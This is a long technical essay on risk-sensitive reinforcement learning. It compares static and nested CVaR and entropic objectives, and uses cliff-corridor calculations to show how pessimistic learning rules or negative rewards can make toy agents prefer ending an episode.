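The agent can therefore average the exponential in stages, one state at a time. Taking logarithms gives a Bellman equation:

U(s) = max over a of { r + (1/β) log E[exp(βU(s′))] }

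Without discounting, this value equals the entropic value of the whole return, so the static and nested objectives coincide. We can also see this from the imaginary opponent in the previous section. Under entropic risk, the opponent incurs a penalty for every distortion of the probabilities, and the penalty for an episode is the sum of the penalties at each step. Applying the penalty once to the whole episode therefore gives the same result as applying it at every step.

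Discounting breaks the match. The return is now r + γG′, so the future enters as exp(βγG′), and the agent has to value the next state with the parameter βγ, the one after it with βγ², and so on. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) write out this recursion in *Beyond Expectation* and credit the observation to Hau and colleagues. Under the static objective, the agent therefore becomes less risk-averse as the episode goes on.

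In the invented cliff crossing, treated as a single gamble that pays out at once, the agent stayed put at β = −0.1. If it will instead face the crossing six steps from now, with γ = 0.9, the β for that moment is −0.053. At that value the detour is worth −26.9 and staying put is worth −30, so the agent plans to take the detour. If it restarted its calculation on arrival, with β back at −0.1, the detour would be worth −57.2 and it would stay put. To carry out its plan, the agent must keep track of time so that it still uses β = −0.053 when it arrives.

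### Adding a target to the state

For static CVaR a clock is not enough, because the agent also has to know how well it has done so far. Bäuerle and Ott found an exact way to include this in 2011. Their method starts from a formula for CVaR, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, restate. In terms of a target return w, it reads

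CVaR_α = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[max(w − G, 0)] }

The term max(w − G, 0) is how far the return falls short of the target. For the detour at α = 0.1, the best target is the ordinary return of −17. A fall leaves the return 93 below the target and has probability 0.005, which gives −17 − 10 × 0.005 × 93 = −21.65, as before.

For any given target, the expected shortfall is a plain average, so an agent can minimise it step by step as long as its state includes the part of the target that is still outstanding. After a reward r, that part becomes

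w′ = (w − r) / γ

The method solves the enlarged problem for every starting target and then picks the target that makes the formula largest. In Gagne and Dayan's problem, a target of 1 is one of the best. The agent collects nothing on the way to B, so its target there is still 1. Going left falls short of it by 3 with probability 0.1, an expected shortfall of 0.3, while going right always falls short by 1. So the agent goes left, as planned, and the value from A is 1 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

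*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a history of the field, traces the general technique to a 1977 paper on expected utility. Under this technique, two agents in the same place can be right to act differently if one is ahead of its target and the other is behind.

It also has practical costs. The target can take any value on a continuous scale, which makes the table of values much larger. Muni and colleagues point out two more problems. The shortfall becomes known only at the end of the episode, so a learning agent gets no feedback until then. And the proof of convergence holds only for a narrow class of unbounded value functions. Among bounded functions, which are what a learning program normally works with, the only solution is a value of zero everywhere, which is useless. Their remedy is to credit each step with the amount by which it reduces the outstanding target:

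step reward = max(w, 0) − max(w − r, 0)

With a target of 5, a reward of 3 counts as 3, but a reward of 7 counts as only 5, because anything beyond the target doesn't reduce the shortfall. This version provably converges from any bounded starting values. A single run also gives a policy for every α, although the algorithms divide the target into a finite grid, which introduces some approximation error.

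### The limits of tracking a risk level

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the risk level instead of the target. Under CVaR at risk level α, the imaginary opponent can multiply a probability by at most 1/α, which Godbout and Durand describe as a budget. If the opponent multiplies the chance of some next state by ξ, the risk level in that state becomes αξ and the remaining budget is divided by ξ. In Gagne and Dayan's problem, the opponent uses its whole budget of 10 to make the visit to B certain. This raises the risk level from 0.1 to 1, so the opponent can't change any probabilities in B, and the agent compares plain averages there. Gagne and Dayan call this approach precommitted CVaR.

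A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to discretize than a target. A single table was also supposed to give the best policy for every starting α. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found a decision problem in which the method returned a suboptimal policy, and in 2025 Godbout and Durand explained why.

In their analysis of that problem, α is 0.5 and the agent moves to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₁, the computed policy takes action a₂ if the risk level is at most 0.5, and a₁ otherwise. In the calculation, the opponent leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes a₂. But the worst half of this agent's episodes are those that visit s₁. To give them their full weight, the opponent would have to double the probability of s₁, which would raise the level to 1, where the policy takes a₁ instead. The calculation therefore never gives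 the results of a₂ their full weight.

Godbout and Durand prove that such errors always overestimate the policy's true CVaR, which is the dangerous direction for an agent that is supposed to be cautious. They also prove that no single table of this kind can always serve every α. In the same problem, agents that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all need the table to list their best action in s₁ at risk level 0.5, but the best action is different for each. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Their result applies to tables indexed by risk level, so it does not contradict the single run of Muni and colleagues, whose table is indexed by the target.

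### How nested pessimism compounds

The nested objective avoids all this bookkeeping by putting the risk measure inside the Bellman equation:

U(s) = max over a of ρ[r + γU(s′)]

Here ρ is a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR at 0.1 over the possible next states. The agent stores one number per state, as in the risk-neutral case. In Gagne and Dayan's first problem, the agent values B at 0, plans from the start to go right at B, and keeps to that plan.

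*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines time consistency for risk measures. If two streams of costs are equal today, and from tomorrow on the agent will judge the first no riskier than the second whatever happens, then it must also judge the first no riskier today. The paper cites a proof that, given a few basic conditions, every measure with this property has the nested form. The precommitted agent also sticks to its plan, but only because it keeps adjusting α based on what has already happened.

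Gagne and Dayan show the drawback of nesting by adding a remote danger. Each action in B now has a 10% chance of leading to state D. From D, the agent gets 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to state E, where it gets −5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the agent starts in A and goes right, its chance of ending with −5 is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

The nested agent works backward with α = 0.1. The worst tenth of outcomes in E is −5, so E is worth −5. The worst tenth of outcomes in D is a move to E, so D is also worth −5. Either action in B has a 10% chance of leading to D, so B is worth −5, and so is going right from A. At each step, the agent takes the worst tenth of values that already reflect only the worst tenth of later outcomes. It therefore goes left for a certain −4. The following table compares the three agents, assuming that the other outcomes in B keep their relative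 probabilities.

| Agent (α = 0.1) | Choice in A | Choice in B | Static CVaR of its policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted CVaR | Right | Left | 0.625 | 1.86 |
| Fixed CVaR | Right | Right | −0.005 | 1.80 |
| Nested CVaR | Left | – | −4 | −4 |

The nested agent gives up nearly 6 points of average return to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of an outcome only 1 point worse than the one it accepts. A designer who saw these figures would probably not endorse that choice.

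The difference comes entirely from the opponent's budget for making bad outcomes more likely. Under static CVaR, the opponent has one budget for the whole episode, so it can multiply the probability of the −5 by 10, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Under nested CVaR, it gets a new budget at every step. It can multiply the chance of B by 10, then the chance of D, then of E, then of the −5 itself. The total factor is 10,000, which makes the −5 certain.

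Compounding can also occur across independent risks, without a chain of events that leads to one disaster. Suppose an agent makes 100 independent crossings by the detour, each with a 0.5% chance of a fall. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, each crossing is worth −21.65, for a total of −2,165, the return from a run with five falls. Five or more falls happen in roughly one run in 6,300. In the worst tenth of runs, the agent falls about 2.1 times on average, and the static CVaR is about −1,891. The nested calculation ignores that bad luck on one crossing usually comes with ordinary luck on most of the others.

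A designer can offset the compounding by choosing a milder α for each step. Gagne and Dayan's second problem has four random steps, and at α = 0.56 the opponent's budgets multiply to 10 over all four. The nested agent then values going right at about 1.7 and goes right. But the right α depends on the number of random steps. With 100 of them, α would have to be about 0.977, and the agent would be almost risk-neutral about any single gamble. Ruszczyński and Zhang use a mild one-step measure, the average of the worst result in a small batch of N possible next states. It can multiply a probability by at most N, which may be as low as 2. Even so, their bound on how much the agent loses while learning contains the factor Nᴴ⁻¹, where H is the number of stages. For N = 2 and ten stages, that factor is 512.

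### What common distributional methods optimise

Distributional reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, produces agents like the fixed CVaR agent in the table. These methods estimate the whole distribution of returns from each state and action. The standard way to make them risk-averse is to choose, in every state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR at a constant α. Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the nested objective. This happens in Gagne and Dayan's second problem, where the optimal policy goes right and then left under the static objective and left immediately under the nested one, but the fixed agent goes right twice.

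Lim and Malik proposed a repair in which the threshold for a bad return moves as the agent collects rewards. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that the repair works only for CVaR, that its threshold comes from the learned distribution, which may be wrong, and that Lim and Malik did not prove that their learning rule converges. It offers an alternative with a convergence proof that also covers other risk measures. We cannot blame CVaR for a poor result from an unrepaired "CVaR agent" without checking what the agent was optimising.

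### Quitting at the start

Gagne and Dayan also compared the three agents on a grid with lava below it. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move left or right. Leaving the grid on the right gives a reward of 3, and leaving on the left, which represents quitting, gives a reward of -2. Any move may accidentally send the agent down a row, and moving right is twice as likely to do so as moving left. An agent that drops off the bottom row lands in the lava and gets a reward of -15.

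At α = 0.18, the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every cell, including those just above the lava. The fixed agent also sets out for the goal, but if it slips to a lower row, it turns around and tries to quit. The nested agent quits at the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike, either all pursuing the goal or all quitting immediately.

By a rough calculation, a risk-neutral agent facing a certain penalty of 2 for quitting would quit only if the chance of landing in the lava were above 28%. Static CVaR at 0.18 multiplies probabilities by up to 5.6, so an agent using it would quit if the true chance were above 5%. The nested agent can apply this factor to every slip, so it can multiply the probability of a fall that takes three slips by about 171.

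Gagne and Dayan computed the precommitted policy with Chow and colleagues' method two years before the counterexample appeared, so the policy may not be exactly optimal. The nested agent's decision to quit does not depend on that method.

The precommitted agent's behaviour can also be criticised. It would have tried to quit if it had started in the bottom row with α = 0.18, but after starting at the top and slipping down to that row, it continues beside the lava because the slips have used up most of the bad luck it had allowed for. Gagne and Dayan note that adjusting α after good or bad luck justifies a form of the gambler's fallacy. Someone watching a robot near a real hazard might well want it to be careful regardless of how it got there.

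### How far apart the two entropic values can be

With entropic risk and discounting, β stays constant under the nested objective but shrinks with each step under the static one. In the example with the crossing six steps ahead, the nested agent values the detour at −57.2 on reaching the crossing, and the static agent values it at −26.9. Discounting shrinks distant rewards under both objectives, but it shrinks the opponent's penalty for distorting distant probabilities only under the nested one.

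Jonnalagadda and colleagues proved in November 2026 that, for any fixed policy of a risk-averse agent, the nested value is never above the static one. They also bounded the gap. If Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards, then

static value − nested value ≤ |β| γ Δ² / [8 (1 − γ²)(1 − γ)²]

As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side grows with the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The gap is zero when transitions are deterministic, and it shrinks in proportion to |β| as |β| approaches zero.

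The cubic growth is in the bound, and actual gaps may be much smaller. With Δ = 1 and |β| = 0.1, the bound is 5.9 at γ = 0.9, where returns can differ by at most 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6,200 but returns can differ by at most 100, so the bound is uninformative unless |β| is below about 0.0016. The result therefore shows that the error is always toward more pessimism, but not how large it is for long tasks and ordinary values of β.

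### The case for each

Much of the case for nested measures is practical. Mortensen and Talebi note that a nested entropic objective always has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state, whereas the static one may lead to plans that the agent would abandon if it replanned later. An agent with a nested objective doesn't need to track the time, a target or a running risk level, and the usual planning algorithms work with small changes.

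Static measures are easier to interpret, as *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) and many other papers observe. A static CVaR of −20 at α = 0.1 means that the worst tenth of episodes average −20, which anyone can check by running the agent many times. A nested value can't be interpreted this way. Muni and colleagues add that nested objectives often make agents overly conservative, which is consistent with Gagne and Dayan's examples.

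Time consistency may not always be a virtue. A time-consistent agent cannot use new information to change its mind about how risky one thing is relative to another. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that this makes nested measures unsuitable for agents that have to keep learning in a changing world. Static measures are also unsuitable in their view, because an agent that never stops would need unlimited memory to compute one, and a measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after it. The objection to time consistency has less force when the agent knows the probabilities in advance, since its plan already covers every observation it could make.

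For a task with known probabilities and a definite end, the static objective seems the better default if the designers care about the total return and can handle the extra state variable. A nested objective makes more sense when the agent must be equally careful at every step, regardless of what happened earlier. Researchers have nonetheless used nested measures on tasks as different as cliff grids and language-model training, often because they are easier to compute. In that case, the designer should consider the number of random steps when setting the parameter, because an α of 0.1 is moderate for a single decision but can make an agent give up when it applies four times in a row.

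## Why low values can make immediate harm look best

Like any error in an agent's values, pessimism changes the agent's choice only if it lowers some values more than others. Gagne and Dayan's nested agent accepted a guaranteed −4 because pessimism had lowered only the value of the alternative.

Low value estimates are most likely to make a harm look best when the harm ends the episode. No rewards follow it, so its value is just its immediate reward, which a learner can estimate accurately after a few tries in a predictable environment. The value of continuing depends on predictions about every later step, and pessimism can lower the prediction at each one. If this happens at enough steps, the harm ends up with the highest estimated value, even when a safe route to the goal exists.

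### Two pessimistic learning rules

Heger's counterpart of Q-learning for the worst-case criterion, Q̂-learning, has the following update, as García and Fernández give it:

Q̂(S, A) ← min { Q̂(S, A), R + γ max Q̂(S′, a) }

The agent keeps either its old estimate or the new target, whichever is lower. Estimates can therefore only fall, so the table of estimates has to start with high values. One slip on an icy step permanently lowers the value of that step, however many times the agent crosses it safely afterwards. If someone later put up a railing, the agent would have to discard the old table to benefit from it.

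This rule is pessimistic only about chance. Its target uses a maximum, which is equivalent to assuming that the agent will choose well from the next state onward. So when every action has only one possible result, Q̂-learning learns the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003 as a compromise between Q-learning and the worst case, is pessimistic about the agent's own choices. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, write it in a form equivalent to

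Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γ ( (1 − β) max Q(S′, a) + β min Q(S′, a) ) − Q(S, A) ]

(García and Fernández omit the final −Q(S, A) from the rule, and without it the estimates would generally not converge.) At β = 0 the full rule is Q-learning. At β = 1 the agent values each action as if it would take the worst available action at every later step. In between, β works like the probability of choosing the worst action at each later step.

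Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of anxiety by Zorowitz and colleagues in which a high β represents the belief that one will fail to avoid danger later. Under ordinary Q-learning, being able to avoid a threat later protects the agent, so it doesn't need to avoid the threat now. With a high β, that protection disappears and fear spreads to situations far from the threat.

The agent's forecast of its own behavior is wrong. Once it has learned its values and stopped exploring, it always takes the highest-valued action, so its true chance of choosing the lowest-valued one is zero. More experience does not correct the forecast because β is part of the rule.

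### A corridor beside a cliff

Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor with a cliff on one side. In each cell it can move forward, which earns −1, or step off the cliff, which earns −100 and ends the episode. The last move forward reaches the goal and ends the episode. There is no discounting and the agent never slips, so the true value of walking to the goal from n moves away is −n. Stepping off is worth −100 from any cell and at any β, because its target doesn't include the value of a next state.

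Let W(n) be the value that β-pessimistic Q-learning settles on for walking when n moves remain. Nothing follows the last move, so W(1) = −1. In earlier cells, as long as walking still looks better than stepping off, the best next action is to walk and the worst is to step off:

W(n) = −1 + (1 − β) W(n − 1) − 100β

With β = 0.5, the estimated values of walking from one to seven moves away from the goal are −1, −51.5, −76.75, −89.4, −95.7, −98.8 and −100.4. At seven moves, stepping off therefore has the higher value, even though walking to the goal would have given a return of −7.

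The recursion has the solution

W(n) = −100 − 1/β + (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ (99 + 1/β)

which holds up to the first cell where W(n) drops below −100. Farther back, stepping off continues to look better, because walking means paying 1 to reach a cell that the agent values at −100 or less. The table shows where the switch happens.

| β | Moves from the goal at which stepping off first looks better | Forecast chance of reaching the goal from there |
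|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% |

The forecast can be worse than the fall, even though the fall is the worst single event in the corridor, because every step carries a penalty. An agent that expects to fall anyway can avoid the penalties for the steps before the fall by falling now. Walking's only advantage in the forecast is the chance of reaching the goal and avoiding the loss of 100. Stepping off therefore looks better once the expected step penalties exceed 100 times that chance. At seven moves and β = 0.5, the expected penalties total 1.98, while the chance of success is worth only 1.56.

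So the step cost is essential. Without it, W(n) would equal −100 × [1 − (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹], which stays above −100 for any β below 1, and the agent would keep walking however long the corridor was.

Without discounting, a larger penalty for falling does very little to stop an agent from stepping off. With β = 0.5, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 shifts the switch from seven moves to ten, and a penalty of a million shifts it to twenty. The larger penalty lowers the value of stepping off, but it lowers the estimated value of walking by nearly as much.

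Less drastic harms become attractive much sooner. Suppose the agent could leave the corridor from its first cell for a reward of −20. With β = 0.1, it values walking at −11.9 from two moves away and −21.7 from three. It would therefore accept −20 to avoid a three-move walk with a total reward of −3. We should probably expect many more agents to quit than to do something as drastic as stepping off a cliff.

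The same calculation can be correct for a different agent. If a SARSA agent explores this corridor with ε = 0.1, half of its random moves take it over the edge, so it falls with probability 0.05 at each step. It learns the same values as β-pessimistic Q-learning with β = 0.05, and it starts to prefer stepping off when the walk is 36 moves long. That preference is right as long as the agent keeps exploring, because its average return from walking would be slightly below −100. A β-pessimistic agent that no longer explores has the same values, but it makes no random moves that could take it over the edge, so stepping off is the wrong choice.

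### Hurrying the fall or putting it off

With discounting, an agent has a reason to delay a loss. Let c be the cost of a step and L the loss from a fall. An agent that is certain to fall can do so now, for −L, or take one more step first, for −c − γL. Falling now is better only if

c > (1 − γ) L

The left side is what the agent saves by skipping the step, and the right side is what it gains by postponing the loss. In the corridor, c is 1 and L is 100, so the agent hurries if γ is above 0.99, delays if γ is below 0.99, and is indifferent at exactly 0.99.

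The condition also decides the matter for an agent that is less than certain of falling. As the corridor gets longer, the discounted version of W(n) approaches

−(c + γβL) / (1 − γ(1 − β))

and this is below −L exactly when c is greater than (1 − γ)L, whatever the value of β. With γ = 0.999 and β = 0.5, the agent still steps off at seven moves. With γ = 0.99 or less, it never does, at any β and any distance. Another way to put the condition is that c/(1 − γ), the cost of walking forever, has to exceed the cost of the fall.

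With discounting, a large enough penalty therefore keeps the agent from stepping off, however long the corridor is. At γ = 0.995, any penalty of 200 or more does this, but with a penalty of 100 the agent still steps off if the corridor is long enough.

The condition assumes that the agent expects the same loss later that it could take now. If it expects a worse loss L′ one step ahead, it takes L now whenever L < c + γL′. Gagne and Dayan's nested agent was in this position. It had no step cost to avoid, but it expected a reward of −5 later and could take −4 now.

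Delaying can also do harm. Suppose the corridor's start is set back from the cliff, so that the agent there can only wait, at a reward of −1 per step, or walk the corridor, which takes seven moves in all. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the agent values waiting at −69.7 and walking at −83.0, so it waits, even though the true return is −10 for waiting forever and −5.2 for walking. This error comes from the same discounting that kept the agent from stepping off the cliff in the earlier example.

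An agent with no pessimism can also gamble to delay a catastrophe, as Chen (2026) shows in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*. In one example, the agent has a numerical position, and reaching zero is a catastrophe worth −100,000. A safe action lowers the position by 16. A risky one raises it by 30 with probability 0.4 and lowers it by 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. Both actions lower the position on average, so the catastrophe eventually happens under any policy. The best policy still gambles in the 16 positions nearest to zero, because only a win there can delay the catastrophe. With γ = 0.95, one step of delay is worth about 5,000, far more than the few points at stake in each move. Chen solved 69 problems in which every action lowers the position on average, and in all of them the best policy gambled when closest to the catastrophe.

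Her agent averages over outcomes using their true probabilities. Someone who saw only its behaviour might call it reckless, and might say the same of the corridor agent for stepping off, but only her agent's forecast is correct.

### When a fall leads back to the start

In the standard cliff-walking task, a fall earns −100 and returns the agent to the start, so stepping off does not let the agent avoid the walk. The value of stepping off is −100 plus the value of starting again, which includes all the pessimism about the walk.

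We can work this out for the two-action corridor with seven moves, β = 0.5 and no discounting. From the start, the agent values walking at −12,727 and stepping off at −12,927, so it walks. In general, the gap at the start is 100/(1 − β), and in cells nearer the goal it is larger. The agent therefore never prefers to step off at any β below 1. (At β = 1 there is no finite answer, since the agent expects to fall and start over endlessly, and its estimates keep sinking.)

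These estimates are more than a hundred times as pessimistic as those in the version where a fall ends the episode, yet the agent now behaves correctly. The size of an underestimate is a poor guide to the damage it does, which depends on whether the pessimism leaves some option unaffected.

Returning to the start does not stop the agent from refusing to walk. If the start is set back from the cliff and the agent can again wait there, then with γ = 0.9 it values waiting at −205 and walking at −249, so it stays where it is.

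### Slippery ground and ties

So far, walking straight ahead along the corridor has been safe. Now suppose that each move forward carries a small chance of slipping over the edge, which again gives −100 and ends the episode.

Q̂-learning gave correct values on dry ground, but without discounting, a single slip on the last move is now enough to make them wrong. The value of walking from the last cell drops to −100, the same as stepping off. The value of walking from the cell before it then drops to −101, because the agent receives −1 for moving to a cell worth −100, and the same happens in every earlier cell. When two or more moves remain, the agent therefore prefers stepping off to walking, even if the chance of slipping is one in a million.

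With γ at 0.95, walking and stepping off tie. The worst outcome of walking is an immediate slip, because later slips are discounted. Once the agent has slipped at least once in each cell, every walking value is −100, the same as for stepping off, so a one-in-a-million risk has the same value as a certainty. If the agent breaks ties at random, it has a one-in-two chance of stepping off in each cell and gets through seven cells less than 1% of the time.

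Ties are easier to fix than a strict preference for harm. The agent can rank actions by their worst case and break ties by their average, which would send it straight down the corridor. It could also use Heger's later refinement, the α-value, which ignores very unlikely returns. With a one-in-a-million chance of slipping on each move, a seven-move walk ends in a fall about seven times in a million, far below any α a designer is likely to choose.

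CVaR can also make a fall look best even when the forecast is accurate. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of slipping on each move, and stepping off at once returns −100. Over seven moves the agent falls 6.8% of the time, and its average return is −13.5. An agent that maximises static CVaR at α = 0.1 walks, because the worst tenth of walks averages −72.2. At α = 0.05 it steps off at once, because the worst twentieth averages −103.9. Those walks all end in falls, most of them after the agent has already been penalised for a few steps.

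I would not want to dismiss this as a quirk of one formula.

An objective that counts only the outcomes in which the agent falls treats the steps before the fall as wasted. The remedy here is a larger α. More data would not change the agent's choice, because its probabilities are already right.

### When the rewards favour ending the episode

An agent may also end an episode early because that really does earn the most reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for idealised agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their framework, the agent receives an observation and a reward after each action, and the probabilities of all possible observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions.

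Their first theorem shows that, for an agent that maximises its expected reward, death of this kind is equivalent to entering a state that pays 0 forever. Two results follow for an agent that knows its environment exactly:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, and some available action has a value other than 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one exists.

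The proofs use the fact that certain death is worth 0. In the first case, the other action must be worth more than 0, and in the second, everything else is worth less. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Such a shift normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but it does here because it changes every reward except the implicit 0 for death.

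Martin and colleagues also considered AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that no computer could run. They proved that, under certain assumptions, its estimate of the risk of death along the path it follows tends to zero, even if the risk is real. AIXI only observes its own survival, so each time it survives, the world looks safer to it. This is the opposite of the error in Q̂-learning, where one bad result outweighs any number of good ones.

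The negative-reward problem arises in ordinary control tasks, where engineers often stop a simulation once a robot has fallen over. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, studied a controller that has to balance a pendulum upright. The controller has one adjustable number and is penalised at every step for leaning and for effort. Without early stopping, there is a good setting near −0.1 and a poor one near 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the controller makes no effort. Stopping the episode when the pendulum leans too far removes that poor setting but creates another at 0.5, where an optimiser can get stuck because driving the pendulum over the limit ends the penalties.

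Hämäläinen and colleagues list three remedies: a penalty for ending early, a bonus for each step the agent survives, or rewards that are never negative. Using only non-negative rewards avoids having to tune a penalty or bonus, but it slowed optimisation in their trajectory experiments.

How a learning program handles the end of an episode can have the same effect. Most programs assign a value of 0 to whatever follows. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State…*, points out that this is neutral only if rewards average zero. If a failed robot would have kept receiving a reward of −1 per step, with γ = 0.99, the state after failure should have a value of −100, so assigning it 0 makes failure look far too good.

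Kobayashi tested this on a double pendulum by shifting its rewards to be always positive or always negative. With the value after termination set to zero, as is usual, one learning algorithm scored 8,662 on average with positive rewards and 35.5 with negative ones. When Kobayashi deliberately set that value too low, the score with negative rewards rose to 8,132. A second algorithm showed the same pattern, but results on an arm-reaching task were mixed.

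This remedy is itself a pessimistic estimate. Pessimism is protective if it lowers the estimated value of ending an episode more than that of continuing, because the agent then has more reason to keep going. If it lowers the value of continuing more, the agent has more reason to stop.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the agent should carry on in the first and stop in the second. The researchers tried three implementations of one method for learning from expert demonstrations. Two matched the expert when carrying on was right and did worse than random when stopping was right. The third had the opposite bias, so either test alone would have missed the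 fault in at least one implementation.

### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

The corridor can produce both problems. If the goal is 150 moves away, an ordinary Q-learning agent steps off the cliff because walking loses 150 points and falling loses 100. Its forecast is correct but the rewards are badly set, and a penalty above 150 for falling fixes this. If the goal is seven moves away and β is 0.5, walking already scores 93 points better than falling, and the agent steps off because its forecast is wrong. Without discounting, a penalty of 150 would be just enough to make it walk from there, but it would still step off from eight moves away.

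A designer can tell whether the rewards or the pessimism is the cause by recalculating the values with β set to 0. If ending the episode still has the highest value, the rewards need changing; otherwise, the pessimism is the cause. This requires a second table of ordinary values, since the pessimistic table no longer contains them, but the agent can also use the second table as a check while it runs. If walking had a value of −100.4 in one table and −7 in the other, the agent could stop and report the disagreement before stepping off.

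The best policy can be cautious near a disaster without being pessimistic. In another of Chen's examples, a safe action gains 1 per step and a risky one gains 5.1 on average but can lose 30. The best policy takes the safe action in the 30 positions nearest to ruin. It already weighs good and bad outcomes equally, so setting β to 0 would not change it.

When pessimism is the cause, the most direct remedy is to make the forecast match the agent's actual behavior. If the agent makes mistakes 1% of the time, the forecast should assume the same rate, as Expected Sarsa's does when it averages over the agent's actual policy. If a designer wants an extra margin of caution, β should be smaller in longer tasks, because the agent applies β again at every step.

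Changing the rewards can also help. Suppose moves and falls both earn 0 and reaching the goal earns 100. Walking is then worth 100(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹, which is above 0 for any β below 1, so stepping off never looks better. Discounting can replace the penalty for each move as the incentive to reach the goal quickly. But the advantage of walking shrinks quickly. At 24 moves and β = 0.5 it is about 0.00001, so a small estimation error would be enough to reverse it. On slippery ground, both actions are worth 0 under the worst-case criterion, so the agent would still need a tie-breaking rule.

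Finally, a designer can forbid the harmful action. In the dry corridor this works completely. The agent can no longer step off, and the worst next action in its forecast is no longer a fall, so β no longer affects the values and they return to −n. On slippery ground this helps less, because the agent can still fall by accident and may still prefer to stay where it is. The designer also has to know in advance which actions to forbid, which is easy for a cliff in a corridor and much harder for a robot in a house.

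## Cliff-walking experiments with pessimistic learners

The corridor calculations predict that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will step off the edge or stay at the start. Experiments with pessimistic learners on several versions of the cliff-walking grid seem to conflict. Some agents never reached the goal, while others took a sensible detour and performed better as a result. The grids differ as much as the learners do, and much of the disagreement comes from which mistakes each grid made possible.

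### Gaskett's stochastic cliff

In 2003 Gaskett tested Heger's worst-case rule, Q̂-learning, in a cliff world with random moves. The agent never reached the goal, and Gaskett found Q̂-learning so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. According to García and Fernández, the agent chose its actions greedily, so random exploration cannot explain its failures. A compromise rule, β-pessimistic Q-learning, was about as pessimistic at β = 0.5, but its agent reached the goal in some cases.

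The survey doesn't report the layout, slip rate or scores for these tests, so readers can't tell from it whether the agents fell by accident, stepped off on purpose or wandered until time ran out.

A worst-case learner treats every possible slip as certain. If every move toward the goal can slip in another direction, no route is guaranteed to reach the goal, so the agent has no reason to try.

García and Fernández describe β-pessimistic Q-learning at β = 1 as the minimax algorithm. This is only loosely true, because its value estimates are based on the agent making bad choices later, not on the environment producing bad outcomes. The method is still strongly pessimistic at β = 0.5. On a 13-move route, it values the first move as if the agent had a 1 in 4,096 chance of making the remaining 12 choices well.

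### The same rule as a model of attack

*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) uses the same target as β-pessimistic Q-learning for a different purpose. It defines the weight on the worst next action, κ, as the probability that an attacker takes control in the next state and picks that action. The paper compares its method, Q(κ), to Gaskett's. If attacks really happen at the rate κ, the learned values are right and the agent's caution is justified, but if there are no attacks, the same values are too low.

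The agent can prepare for an attack without experiencing one, because its designers set ϰ. They can also replace the attacker with a milder controller. In the general form of the method, they list several possible controllers and give each a probability. One of these might pick actions at random to represent a faulty component, and beside a cliff it would step off only one time in four.

Klima and colleagues proved that Q(κ) converges for any fixed ϰ, and that it converges to the ordinary optimal values if ϰ shrinks to zero during training. A designer could therefore use pessimism to protect an agent early in training and then phase out the pessimism.

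The cliff-walking experiments used the textbook rewards, no discounting, and a fixed exploration rate of ε = 0.1. In one set of tests, the agents trained with no disturbance, with random moves 10% of the time, or with attacks 10% of the time. Over the first 100 episodes, Q(κ) and a similar version of Expected Sarsa earned more reward than the ordinary methods, especially under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, these two methods beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as ordinary Expected Sarsa.

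Some of the early advantage probably has little to do with attacks, since a target calculated on the assumption that some moves will be bad also suits an agent that is still exploring.

In a second set of tests, Klima and colleagues trained the agents without attacks and then attacked them at rates from 0.1% to 20% per state. Q(κ), with ϰ set to the true rate, compared well with the other methods but was sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA. In a third set, they kept ϰ at 0.1 while the true rate ranged from 2.5% to 20%. The pessimistic methods then did about as well as SARSA, whose results were unstable.

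The third set of tests is weak evidence that overestimating the danger by a factor of four does little harm, because keeping away from the edge was the right choice at every attack rate tested. The edge route passes ten exposed cells after the start, and a fall from one of them loses the agent about 107 points, including the distance it has to walk again. The route one row higher is two moves longer, but a single attack there cannot cause a fall. By a rough calculation, the higher route is better whenever the attack rate is above roughly 1 in 500, and every rate in these tests was far above that.

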